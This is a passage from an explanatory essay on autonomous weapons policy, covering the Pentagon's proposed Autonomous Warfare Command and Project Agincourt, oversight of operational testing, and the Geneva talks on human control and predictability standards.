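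The Pentagon is reorganising the people who would do this work. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until October 2027 to get the command started. Owen West, who is on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the team planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027.

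National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a plan in which West's office would recommend investments, coordinate requirements with the services, and try out a purchasing method that connects operators, developers and manufacturers. This is close to the integrators' job, and it would be an improvement if the office hears from operators before developers have fixed the list of outcomes. A separate task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. The command is still a proposal. The president can create it and notify Congress, but some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

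A Senate committee's bill would set up a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. This could help, since testers who work beside operators learn quickly what goes wrong. But the command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and win "the cost exchange", and an officer whose success depends on delivering boats quickly has little reason to spend a month looking for the case in which they fail. The current directive has a separate director oversee operational testing, and that is worth keeping in the update.

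### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that the review conference that November extended the group's work until 2028, when the experts are to recommend a legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol.

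States describe the role they want humans to play in similar terms. The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NATO for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove. American officials have preferred "judgment" because a commander can exercise it before launch, even with no control afterwards. A well-planned patrol by a boat that nobody can contact might therefore be acceptable under the American wording, but it would not be under a strict reading of "control".

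The ICRC focuses on predictability. According to Anews, it wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. What the ban on unpredictable weapons would cover depends on which kind of predictability states mean. The patrol boat might count as technically predictable, but few weapons that roam a wide area for long would meet a standard that required predictable effects.

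The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted that both belonged to a group of countries that had resisted a treaty for years. Both have argued that the law of war already applies. In earlier sessions, Russia also maintained that each state should decide how people control its weapons, and that the official who orders their use is responsible. This position identifies a responsible person, but Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander still applies.

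The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference, and 163 had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. But the convention in Geneva works by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum. A majority there could start negotiations, but it could not make the United States or Russia accept the result.
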